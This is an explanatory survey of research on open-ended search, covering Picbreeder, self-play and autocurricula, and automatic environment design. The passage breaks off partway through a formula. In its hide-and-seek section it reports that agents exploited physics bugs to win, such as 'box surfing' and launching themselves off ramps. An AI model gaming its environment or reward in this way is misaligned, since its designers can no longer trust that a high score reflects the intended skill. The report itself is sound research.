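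People can recognise something interesting without deciding beforehand what to look for. The website Picbreeder (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) let visitors choose which images to breed. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the most interesting ones, and got 15 new variations on them. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated each point's colour from its position, and NEAT varied these networks. Visitors could publish images for anyone to breed further. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

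The images began as blobs and colour gradients, and some of their descendants were recognisable faces, animals and vehicles. An article carried by SPE recounts that Stanley, one of the site's creators, was playing with it when an image of an alien turned into a race car. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestors of a car on the site back through a frog and an eye to a face. Someone trying to get a car by always choosing the most car-like image would have had little reason to choose any of these earlier images.

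Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, used the website Picbreeder to study the effect of setting a goal in advance. Evolution towards a chosen target failed to reproduce what the site's users had found. They argue that the algorithm cannot be the cause of the failure, since it had already produced those results when nobody was aiming for them.

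Stanley and Lehman generalized from observations like these in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal don't resemble it, so nobody aiming at the goal would have sought them. They therefore think it is better to collect interesting things for their own sake and see where they lead. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the goal is, the less a score based on it helps guide the search.

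Later work on the Picbreeder images makes the evidence less one-sided. Earle and colleagues report that adding quality diversity helps a search reproduce a known image, and that gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure reproduces one well. Aiming at a goal can therefore succeed when the method has better information about which way to move. But gradient descent needs the finished image to compare against, and copying a known image, such as the skull, is easier than discovering it, which people had already done by browsing.

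One weakness of the argument is that we recognise stepping stones only in hindsight. Once the car exists, we can see that the frog was useful, but that doesn't help us identify useful candidates beforehand. So the argument supports keeping many different candidates more strongly than it supports having no goals. In the mazes and in MAP-Elites, keeping many candidates also helped reach goals that researchers had set.

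Picbreeder also suggests an answer to the objection about worthless novelty. Its users ignored differences that meant nothing to them, without having to say what they were looking for. Some newer systems use a language model to make the same judgement. The search then depends on what the model rates as interesting, and may stop finding new things if the model keeps choosing the same kinds of results.

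### How artificial worlds level off

The artificial life worlds had no judge. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray presented in 1992, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a simulated computer. Parasites appeared that exploited other programs, the other programs became immune, and the cycle began again. Nobody had programmed this arms race. But Lehman and Stanley, reviewing this work, report that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new.

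Larry Yaeger's Polyworld gave its creatures bodies in a two-dimensional world, with survival as their only goal. They began to flock and forage, though no one had programmed them to, but innovation eventually seemed to slow there too. Alastair Channon built Geb partly to answer criticisms of Polyworld. Geb passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution that Mark Bedau and colleagues had devised, but it came nowhere near the variety or complexity of nature.

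Many researchers concluded that the worlds were too simple and needed to be more lifelike. Lehman and Stanley suspected instead that the worlds relied too much on selection. They cite biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that selection did not drive the growth of complexity in nature. On this view, the first cells were about as simple as a living thing can be, so random drift could do little except make them more complex. Strong selection could even hinder that growth by removing anything that departs from a successful design. Lehman and Stanley call this view of evolution controversial, and their maze experiments don't test it, but it explains why they searched for novelty directly instead of building a more lifelike world.

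### A definition of open-endedness

Geb passed a test of open-endedness and still disappointed people, so it matters what such a test measures. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, base their definition on an observer who tries to predict what comes next. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as images, scientific papers or ways of playing a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E means the average over chance:

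- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T, and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always find harder artifacts to predict further on, and an observer who sees more of the history will predict any later artifact better. With invented errors, part of the pattern might look like this:

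| Artifacts seen | Error on no. 20 | Error on no. 40 | Error on no. 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The errors grow from left to right, which is novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which is learnability.

White noise on a television fails the test. Nobody can predict the next picture exactly, but once the observer has learned how random the dots are, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a television that is occasionally switched to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch brings something new, but it fails on learnability because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

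A finished chess engine also fails, because although its games differ, it always chooses its moves in the same way. An observer who has fully learned how it plays will find nothing new in later games. An engine that is still improving by playing against itself can pass if we treat its successive versions as the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues make this argument about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but it also applies to chess. Strong human players found AlphaGo's moves surprising, and they could improve their results against it by studying how it played.

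Different observers can judge the same program differently. Someone who already knew perfect play, and looked only at how often each version won against it, would never find a version novel. An average player would stop learning from the program once its play became too strange to follow. A system can also pass the test without having explored its subject thoroughly. Researchers later found strategies that beat strong Go programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

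Science meets the test for open-endedness most naturally. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising. What counts as interesting depends on how the student measures prediction error, which would normally cover a paper's methods and results but not its font.

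Taken literally, the definition's learnability condition requires every additional artifact to improve every later prediction, so a single irrelevant paper would disqualify a laboratory. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a looser version, in which more history rarely makes predictions worse. The definition also requires novelty to continue forever, which nobody can check, so in practice they ask whether a system is open-ended over a given period. They estimate that AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a vast collection of simulated tasks, is open-ended for about one month, because novelty began to level off after that much training. Novelty would also level off in POET, which invents obstacle courses for its agents, once the agents could cross every terrain it can generate.

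The observer's memory also limits how long a search can stay open-ended. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, and the article on the chain rule will then make less sense despite all the reading that came before it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human technology can stay open-ended for us only because we compress what we know into a form we can collectively remember.

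### Language models play Picbreeder

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder to see whether AI judges could keep such a search going. They replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and gave them no target. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the work. At the start of a session, the model saw 100 images from the shared archive and either chose one to breed from or started afresh. It then selected parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations before publishing one image with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published images.

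Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times. They had to fix the number of generations because the models, left to themselves, published almost at once and stopped. They then tested three ingredients that people might have and the models might lack:

- **Random choices.** With a set probability, the program made a random selection in place of the model.
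- **Memory.** The model could see anywhere from none of its earlier steps in the session to all of them.
- **Personalities.** Up to 1,000 short descriptions, which another language model had written, gave the agents different tastes.

The archives were compared on four measures. Recall is how well an archive covers 1,824 everyday nouns, with each noun scored by its best-matching image. Visual coverage is how widely the images spread out in a space where similar images lie close together, and semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions written by a model. Tree balance is high when many different images have descendants and low when most of the archive descends from a few images.

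| Archive | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting (one previous step visible) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Full memory | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Everything at random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

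In the standard setting, the models kept returning to the same images, and some archives held dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. Archives from this setting were hardly more varied than ones produced entirely at random, although they contained more recognisable things. Their low tree balance reflects the same repetition. One car that the models evolved came from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of the steps were already related to cars. The ancestors of the car that people evolved were much less alike.

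Random choices made the archive more varied, but the images became less sharp, and the models still bred from the same few images. Variety rose and fell as the models were given more memory. With no memory, they published duplicates, and seeing one previous step largely stopped this. With ten steps, several runs filled up with near-photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Full memory brought back some variety, but in that setting Earle and colleagues had also asked the model to explain why its image was new, so the added memory may not have been the cause.

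The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tended to fix on one idea and perfect it. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes a similar problem in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026). It says people were still better at noticing a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap, while the models noticed interesting patterns and got stuck on them.

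Sakana AI also compared three networks that each drew a skull: one evolved by the models, one evolved by people, and one trained by gradient descent. When its researchers disturbed the network the models had evolved, the image changed smoothly. The network trained by gradient descent was more fractured inside, and the one people had evolved was the cleanest of the three. This suggests that the way a network is produced affects how well it is organised, and therefore how easily further variation could build on it, but the comparison covered only three networks.

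Personalities helped most, though only in large numbers. With ten, each agent tended to keep to its own part of the archive, and one that was looking for a terracotta colour published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000, an agent rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 images on offer, so it had to build on something it would not have chosen. Semantic coverage then slightly exceeded the human figure. However, 10% to 20% of these archives consisted of dense, mostly grey patterns in which people could recognise nothing. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a model to identify things that aren't there. Their captions were far more varied than those of ordinary random images, so the models probably matched the human score partly by publishing noise.

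## How do agents that train against each other improve?

When agents train against one another, each agent that improves gives the others a new problem to solve. They can therefore learn without someone to decide what counts as new behaviour, which novelty search needs, or what is interesting, which Picbreeder needs.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with the game of Go. A lone player trying to surround as much of an empty board as possible with black stones does best by placing them all along the edge. Once the player finds this solution, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, where black should play depends on what white does, and people have played the resulting game for thousands of years.

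In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that leads a learner from easy problems to hard ones. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence that arises between competing agents an autocurriculum, because nobody has to design it. When one agent changes its strategy, the best reply changes too, so the other agent adapts, and that changes the first agent's problem. The agents don't have to look for anything new for this to happen, as long as they keep trying to win.

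Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, because a copy of the learner is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays a grandmaster loses every game, so the beginner can't tell from the results which moves were better. TD-Gammon, a self-play program from the 1990s, was the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

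At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with one set of network weights for hiders and seekers alike and no selection over a population. They went through six stages:

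| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
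| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | after stage 5 |

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last. Stage 5, which they call box surfing, was possible only because of a quirk in the simulation. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and this worked even when they weren't on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and push itself along, moving the box with it.

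The agents found other faults in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's account, lists hiders who pushed the ramps out of the play area and seekers who launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders ran endlessly away with a box. An agent under pressure to win has no reason to distinguish using a ramp cleverly from exploiting a bug, which matters for safety as well as game design.

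The agents' scores are a poor measure of how much they had learned. One team's gain was the other's loss, so if both sides improved equally, neither score would change. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. So Baker and colleagues had to track the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

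Progress also depended on scale. In the standard setting, reaching stage 4 took 132 million games and 34 hours. Runs that used a quarter as much experience per update, or less, never reached it. Fewer stages appeared when there was less random variation in the walls and starting positions.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues rewarded other agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, which is close to novelty search. When the program described a situation only by the boxes' positions, these agents moved boxes a lot. With a fuller description, they moved boxes much less, presumably because almost anything they did now counted as new. The hide-and-seek agents saw the full description and still learned to use boxes, because boxes helped them win.

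Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful outside the game. They gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained on the novelty reward. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight.

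The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had the skill within the game but couldn't use it elsewhere without a lot more practice. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned each skill in a form tied too closely to the rest of the game to be reused.

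### Why self-play can go in circles

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy built on the last, but that doesn't happen in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent that plays rock trains against a copy of itself. It learns to play paper. Its opponent then plays paper too, so the agent learns scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but in the third round the agent goes back to playing rock.

This happens because "beats" is not transitive in this game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one where, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, an agent that beats its latest version is also better than all the earlier ones. In a nontransitive game, training can improve an agent against one opponent while making it worse against another, and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that there may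 be no best agent.

Such cycles also occur in serious games. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found them among versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Forgetting can also cause cycles. If agents forget how to beat a strategy that died out long ago, it can come back and win, and the agents have to relearn how to beat it. But some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that human experts use, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations, presumably because the new ones were better.

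### Training against the past

An obvious remedy is to train the agent against all its earlier versions, each equally often, which is called fictitious self-play. If those versions played rock, paper and scissors, the agent can't do well by always playing rock, because it still faces the version that played paper.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a more general method, policy-space response oracles. It works like this:

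1. Each player starts with one strategy, which can be random play.
2. The program plays the existing strategies against one another and records the average results in a table.
3. From the table, it calculates how often each player should use each strategy. One option is the Nash equilibrium, a set of mixtures that no player can improve on by changing only their own.
4. For each player, it trains a new agent by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against the others' mixtures.
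5. It adds the new agents to the collection and returns to step 2.

Here is the method on rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock and using the Nash equilibrium:

| Round | Strategies so far | Mixture to train against | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | each a third of the time | nothing does better than break even |

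The first two rounds are the same as in plain self-play. In the third, self-play would train against scissors alone and return to rock, while this method trains against all three strategies and stops. It had to find every strategy in the game before stopping. If that were always necessary, the method would be impractical in large games, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium uses only a small share of the possible strategies.

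Several older methods are the same procedure with a different choice in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives a form of self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. The Nash equilibrium may give some strategies no weight, so the new agent gets no practice against them and may lose to an opponent that uses one. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every strategy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

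The size of the table soon becomes a problem when there are more than two players. If each player has ten strategies, the table has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a less exact version that needs no table. It trains a fixed number of agents in parallel and estimates the mixtures during training.

Another way to get varied opponents is to train many agents at once. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points. For each match, the program drew teammates and opponents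 of similar skill from the population and created a new map. Population-based training adjusted the agents' settings, including how much reward each agent received for events such as picking up a flag.

After about 450,000 games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players, on maps that were new to both. Two professional game testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of their games. The agents reacted faster (258 milliseconds against 559) and aimed better (80% of shots on target against 48%). When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' aim to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. The best comparison agents, trained with rewards set by hand, stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

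### The AlphaStar league

The largest of these projects was AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and scout an opponent they can only partly see. Each step offers about 10^26 possible actions, and many strategies beat one another in cycles. To deal with the cycles, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained agents against a league of past and present agents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

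The league had twelve agents in training, which fell into three groups:

- **Main agents** (three, one for each of the game's races) had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% went to opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to agents that had exposed their weaknesses.
- **Main exploiters** (three) trained only to beat the main agents. They didn't have to be good against anyone else.
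- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Copies of all these agents, almost 900 in total, joined the league as fixed opponents. After its copy joined, a main exploiter started again from an agent that imitated human players, and a league exploiter sometimes did the same. These restarts kept the exploiters trying different lines of attack.

Playing all past opponents equally often would waste most games on ones the agent already beats. AlphaStar instead chose opponents by how often the agent won against them. If x is that win rate, the chance of playing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, which favours hard opponents, or to x(1 − x), which favours equal ones. Here is what the rules give for three past opponents, with invented win rates and p set to 2:

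| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | Favouring hard opponents | Favouring equal opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The main agents normally used the rule that favours hard opponents. Suppose one exploiter among 900 players has found a strategy that always beats the agent. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet this exploiter so rarely that losing to it every time would hardly affect the agent's average score. Under the rule, the agent meets the exploiter often until it learns to counter the strategy. The other rule helped exploiters that were losing nearly every game, because an agent can't learn from its results against an opponent it never beats.

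After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously against people online, with limits on how fast it could act, and ranked above 99.8% of active players with all three races. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI had previously reached the highest league of a major esport while playing the full game. There was also good evidence that training hadn't just cycled through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium mixture over all the agents in the training league, and it gave little weight to older agents, so the recent ones had mostly surpassed them. In smaller test runs, plain self-play also produced strong agents, but they were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions.

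Competition was only part of the reason for this success. Before any league games, AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and that alone put it above 84% of players. During league training, it received a penalty for departing too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues explain that it needed this help because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, which it can't control yet. This is a deceptive problem, like the maze with the dead end, and better opponents don't remove it.

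The opponents in the online matches also didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so the matches didn't test whether someone could find a weakness by playing it repeatedly, as people later did with strong Go programs.

### Language models that play games against themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to test whether playing simple games would make a language model better at mathematics and other reasoning, rather than to train a champion at any game. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

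In this kind of training, the two sides push the same weights in opposite directions, and the rules often favor one side. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracting it from the reward. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the other player −0.3. A win worth 1 then counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder.

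Without the correction, the reasoning that the models wrote before a move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and their average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score rose from 40% to 47%.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. Neither kind of training used problems from the tests.

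| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The smallest model's largest gain was on AMC-23, a set of school competition problems, where its score rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Its MATH500 score, which was already fairly high, rose from 73.4% to 78.2%.

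Liu and colleagues also tried fixed opponents. A model trained against random moves collapsed. One trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model. They conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent, while self-play kept giving the model new problems to solve. As evidence, they note that the self-play model won only 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. This is weak evidence, since a model that had stopped improving would also win about half. The difference on the reasoning tests is more convincing.

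What the model learned from the games is less clear. Another language model searched its answers for three habits of reasoning. Late in training, one habit, working through a problem case by case, appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Another, calculating expected values, appeared in 78% of games and 28% of mathematics solutions. These counts don't show that the model carried the habits over from the games to mathematics.

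Other results suggest that the games mainly brought out abilities the models already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games, and a game with three cards is unlikely to teach much mathematics. The gains were also large only for the base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason gained two points or less. The main comparisons don't include a model trained directly on mathematics problems, so they don't show whether games are a better use of the same computing power.

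Success at other games is hard to interpret too. In matches between models trained on one game each, the poker model won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game of chance that none of them had trained on. This suggests that skill with probabilities transferred from poker, but against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three single-game models won at least 97% of their games of Pig Dice, and so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Over six games against Gemini, the average win rate was 59.5% for the model trained on all three games and 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

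Other researchers have also asked whether such training adds anything new. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) used self-play on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, to try to do more than activate latent abilities. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play teaches tricks specific to the game because it rewards only winning. It therefore gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning is general and adapts to the situation. This requires a judge of the reasoning, which competition was supposed to make unnecessary.

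### How the game limits what agents learn

Self-play can stop producing improvement. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so the reward and its running average are both zero, and the model has nothing left to learn from. Leibo and colleagues expect agents in any game with few strategies to approach an equilibrium and stay there. Baker and colleagues say that their version of hide-and-seek probably has no seventh stage. Agents can keep improving at chess and Go for much longer because those games have an enormous number of possible strategies. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, made sacrifices in chess that surprised people and influenced how professionals play.

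Even in a rich game, agents learn mainly what helps them win, as the shelter-building test showed. More objects, rules and goals would give them more to learn, but designing new environments by hand is slow, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Competing agents solve part of it by becoming new opponents for one another. Someone still has to design the world they compete in, so other researchers have tried to make the training system generate environments too.

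## How can a training system invent its own tasks?

In environment design, a program generates or selects training tasks to suit what the agent can currently learn. Generating tasks at random is rarely enough, because most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the program needs a way to identify the useful ones.

### Obstacle courses and the walkers that cross them

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents obstacle courses while it learns to cross them. A small neural network controls a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A few numbers set the height of each course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

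POET keeps up to 20 pairs, each made up of one course and one walker that trains on it:

1. The first pair is flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. In every iteration, POET improves each walker on its own course with one step of evolution strategies, using 512 noisy copies.
3. At intervals, it makes altered copies of courses on which the walker already scores at least 200. A mutation might make the gaps 0.4 units wider or the stumps 0.2 units higher.
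4. It rejects new courses on which the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to those that differ most from earlier ones. When there are too many pairs, the oldest one leaves.
5. Also at intervals, it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step was essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, a copy of it started on a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat ground. With 3,000 iterations of training, the upright gait learned on the stumps scored 349 on flat ground, while the kneeling gait scored only 309.

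Each run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident, and roughly half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same evolution strategies. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end and scored at least 230. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because a walker loses 100 points for falling and none for standing still. Training a walker on gradually harder courses, from flat ground up to the target course, often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes, but not for the other two.

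The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, the test courses were ones POET had already solved, and users can't choose a course for it to solve. Second, the gradual method got only as much training as POET had spent on the successful walker's line of descent, which leaves out POET's training on other pairs. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detours can lead to solutions that a direct route doesn't reach, but it doesn't show that they take less computation.

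### Counting problems that are new and then solved

POET had so few numbers to vary that it was bound to run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small network that calculates the height of the ground at each point, much as Picbreeder's networks calculate colours. NEAT makes these networks more complex over time, so the ground can take on almost any shape.

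The program can then no longer judge novelty by comparing gap widths, so it compares how the same walkers rank on two courses. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy, so it may come last on flat ground but first among high stumps. If all the walkers rank in the same order on both courses, the program treats the courses as the same kind of challenge, however different they look.

Wang and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether the system was still inventing anything. Their measure, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

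- It is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers of the whole run so far, including archived ones.
- Some walker in the run eventually solves it.

Suppose the program creates three courses. An archived walker easily crosses the first, so it doesn't count. On the second, the best walker scores 120 and none ever finishes, so it doesn't count either. On the third, the best walker also scores 120 at first, but a walker solves the course 900 iterations later, so the count goes up by one.

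The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count rose almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000. It slowed slightly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. Wang and colleagues expect it to flatten eventually, since this walker could physically cross only so many obstacles. The count also weights every course equally, so it can show that new solvable problems keep arriving but not whether they are becoming more important.

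### A task is worth setting if someone else can do it

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one walker in one world, and a designer would have to find new limits for every new kind of task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced such limits with a comparison between two agents. Their method, PAIRED, trains a level designer, the learner, and a second agent that tries the same levels as the learner. The second agent's score minus the learner's is called regret:

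regret = U(second agent) − U(learner)

The designer and the second agent learn to raise this number, and the learner learns to lower it. The table compares this with a simpler scheme, in which the designer's reward is the negative of the learner's score.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

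Under the simpler scheme, the designer does best by building impossible mazes, which teach the learner nothing. When it is rewarded for regret instead, it does best by building the learnable maze. Once the learner also scores 0.9 there, the regret is zero and the designer has to find a harder maze.

Regret can favour the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Suppose agents score more for finishing quickly, and the learner fails in both a short maze and a long one. If the second agent scores 0.9 in the short maze and 0.6 in the long one, the designer gets a higher reward for setting the short one.

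Dennis and colleagues proved what happens if training settles into a Nash equilibrium in which the designer and the second agent are also jointly doing as well as they can. The learner's policy π then makes its worst-case regret as small as possible:

π minimises, over all policies, the maximum over levels θ and rivals π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

The proof treats the designer and the second agent as a single player. Whatever that player gains, the learner loses, so the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies. The result is most useful when the gap between successful and failing scores is larger than the variation within either group. Then, if some policy can succeed on every solvable level, the learner's policy at equilibrium will too.

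In practice, PAIRED's learner fell well short of solving every solvable maze. Dennis and colleagues tested it on human-designed mazes it had never seen, and it solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Learners trained against the simpler designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained on random levels solved neither.

One reason is that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Another is that true regret depends on the best possible score, which nobody knows. The second agent is only another learner, and if both agents fail on a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze. The designer is also hard to train, because it places dozens of blocks before it gets any reward.

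The second agent's particular strengths can also mislead the designer. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a car-racing game in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). The designer settled on tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The tracks became simpler over time, and the learner ended up driving badly even on simple ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reported that several changes, including rewards for more random behaviour, made PAIRED perform about as well as the methods that had outperformed it.

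### Selecting levels instead of designing them

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) makes levels with a random generator that needs no training, then chooses which ones the learner plays again. The learner's network predicts how much reward it will get, and each level is scored by the size of the error in these predictions. The error is small on levels the learner always fails, because the network predicts failure, and also on levels it has mastered. It is largest on levels where the learner succeeds only some of the time.

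The chance of replaying a level mixes two distributions:

P = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

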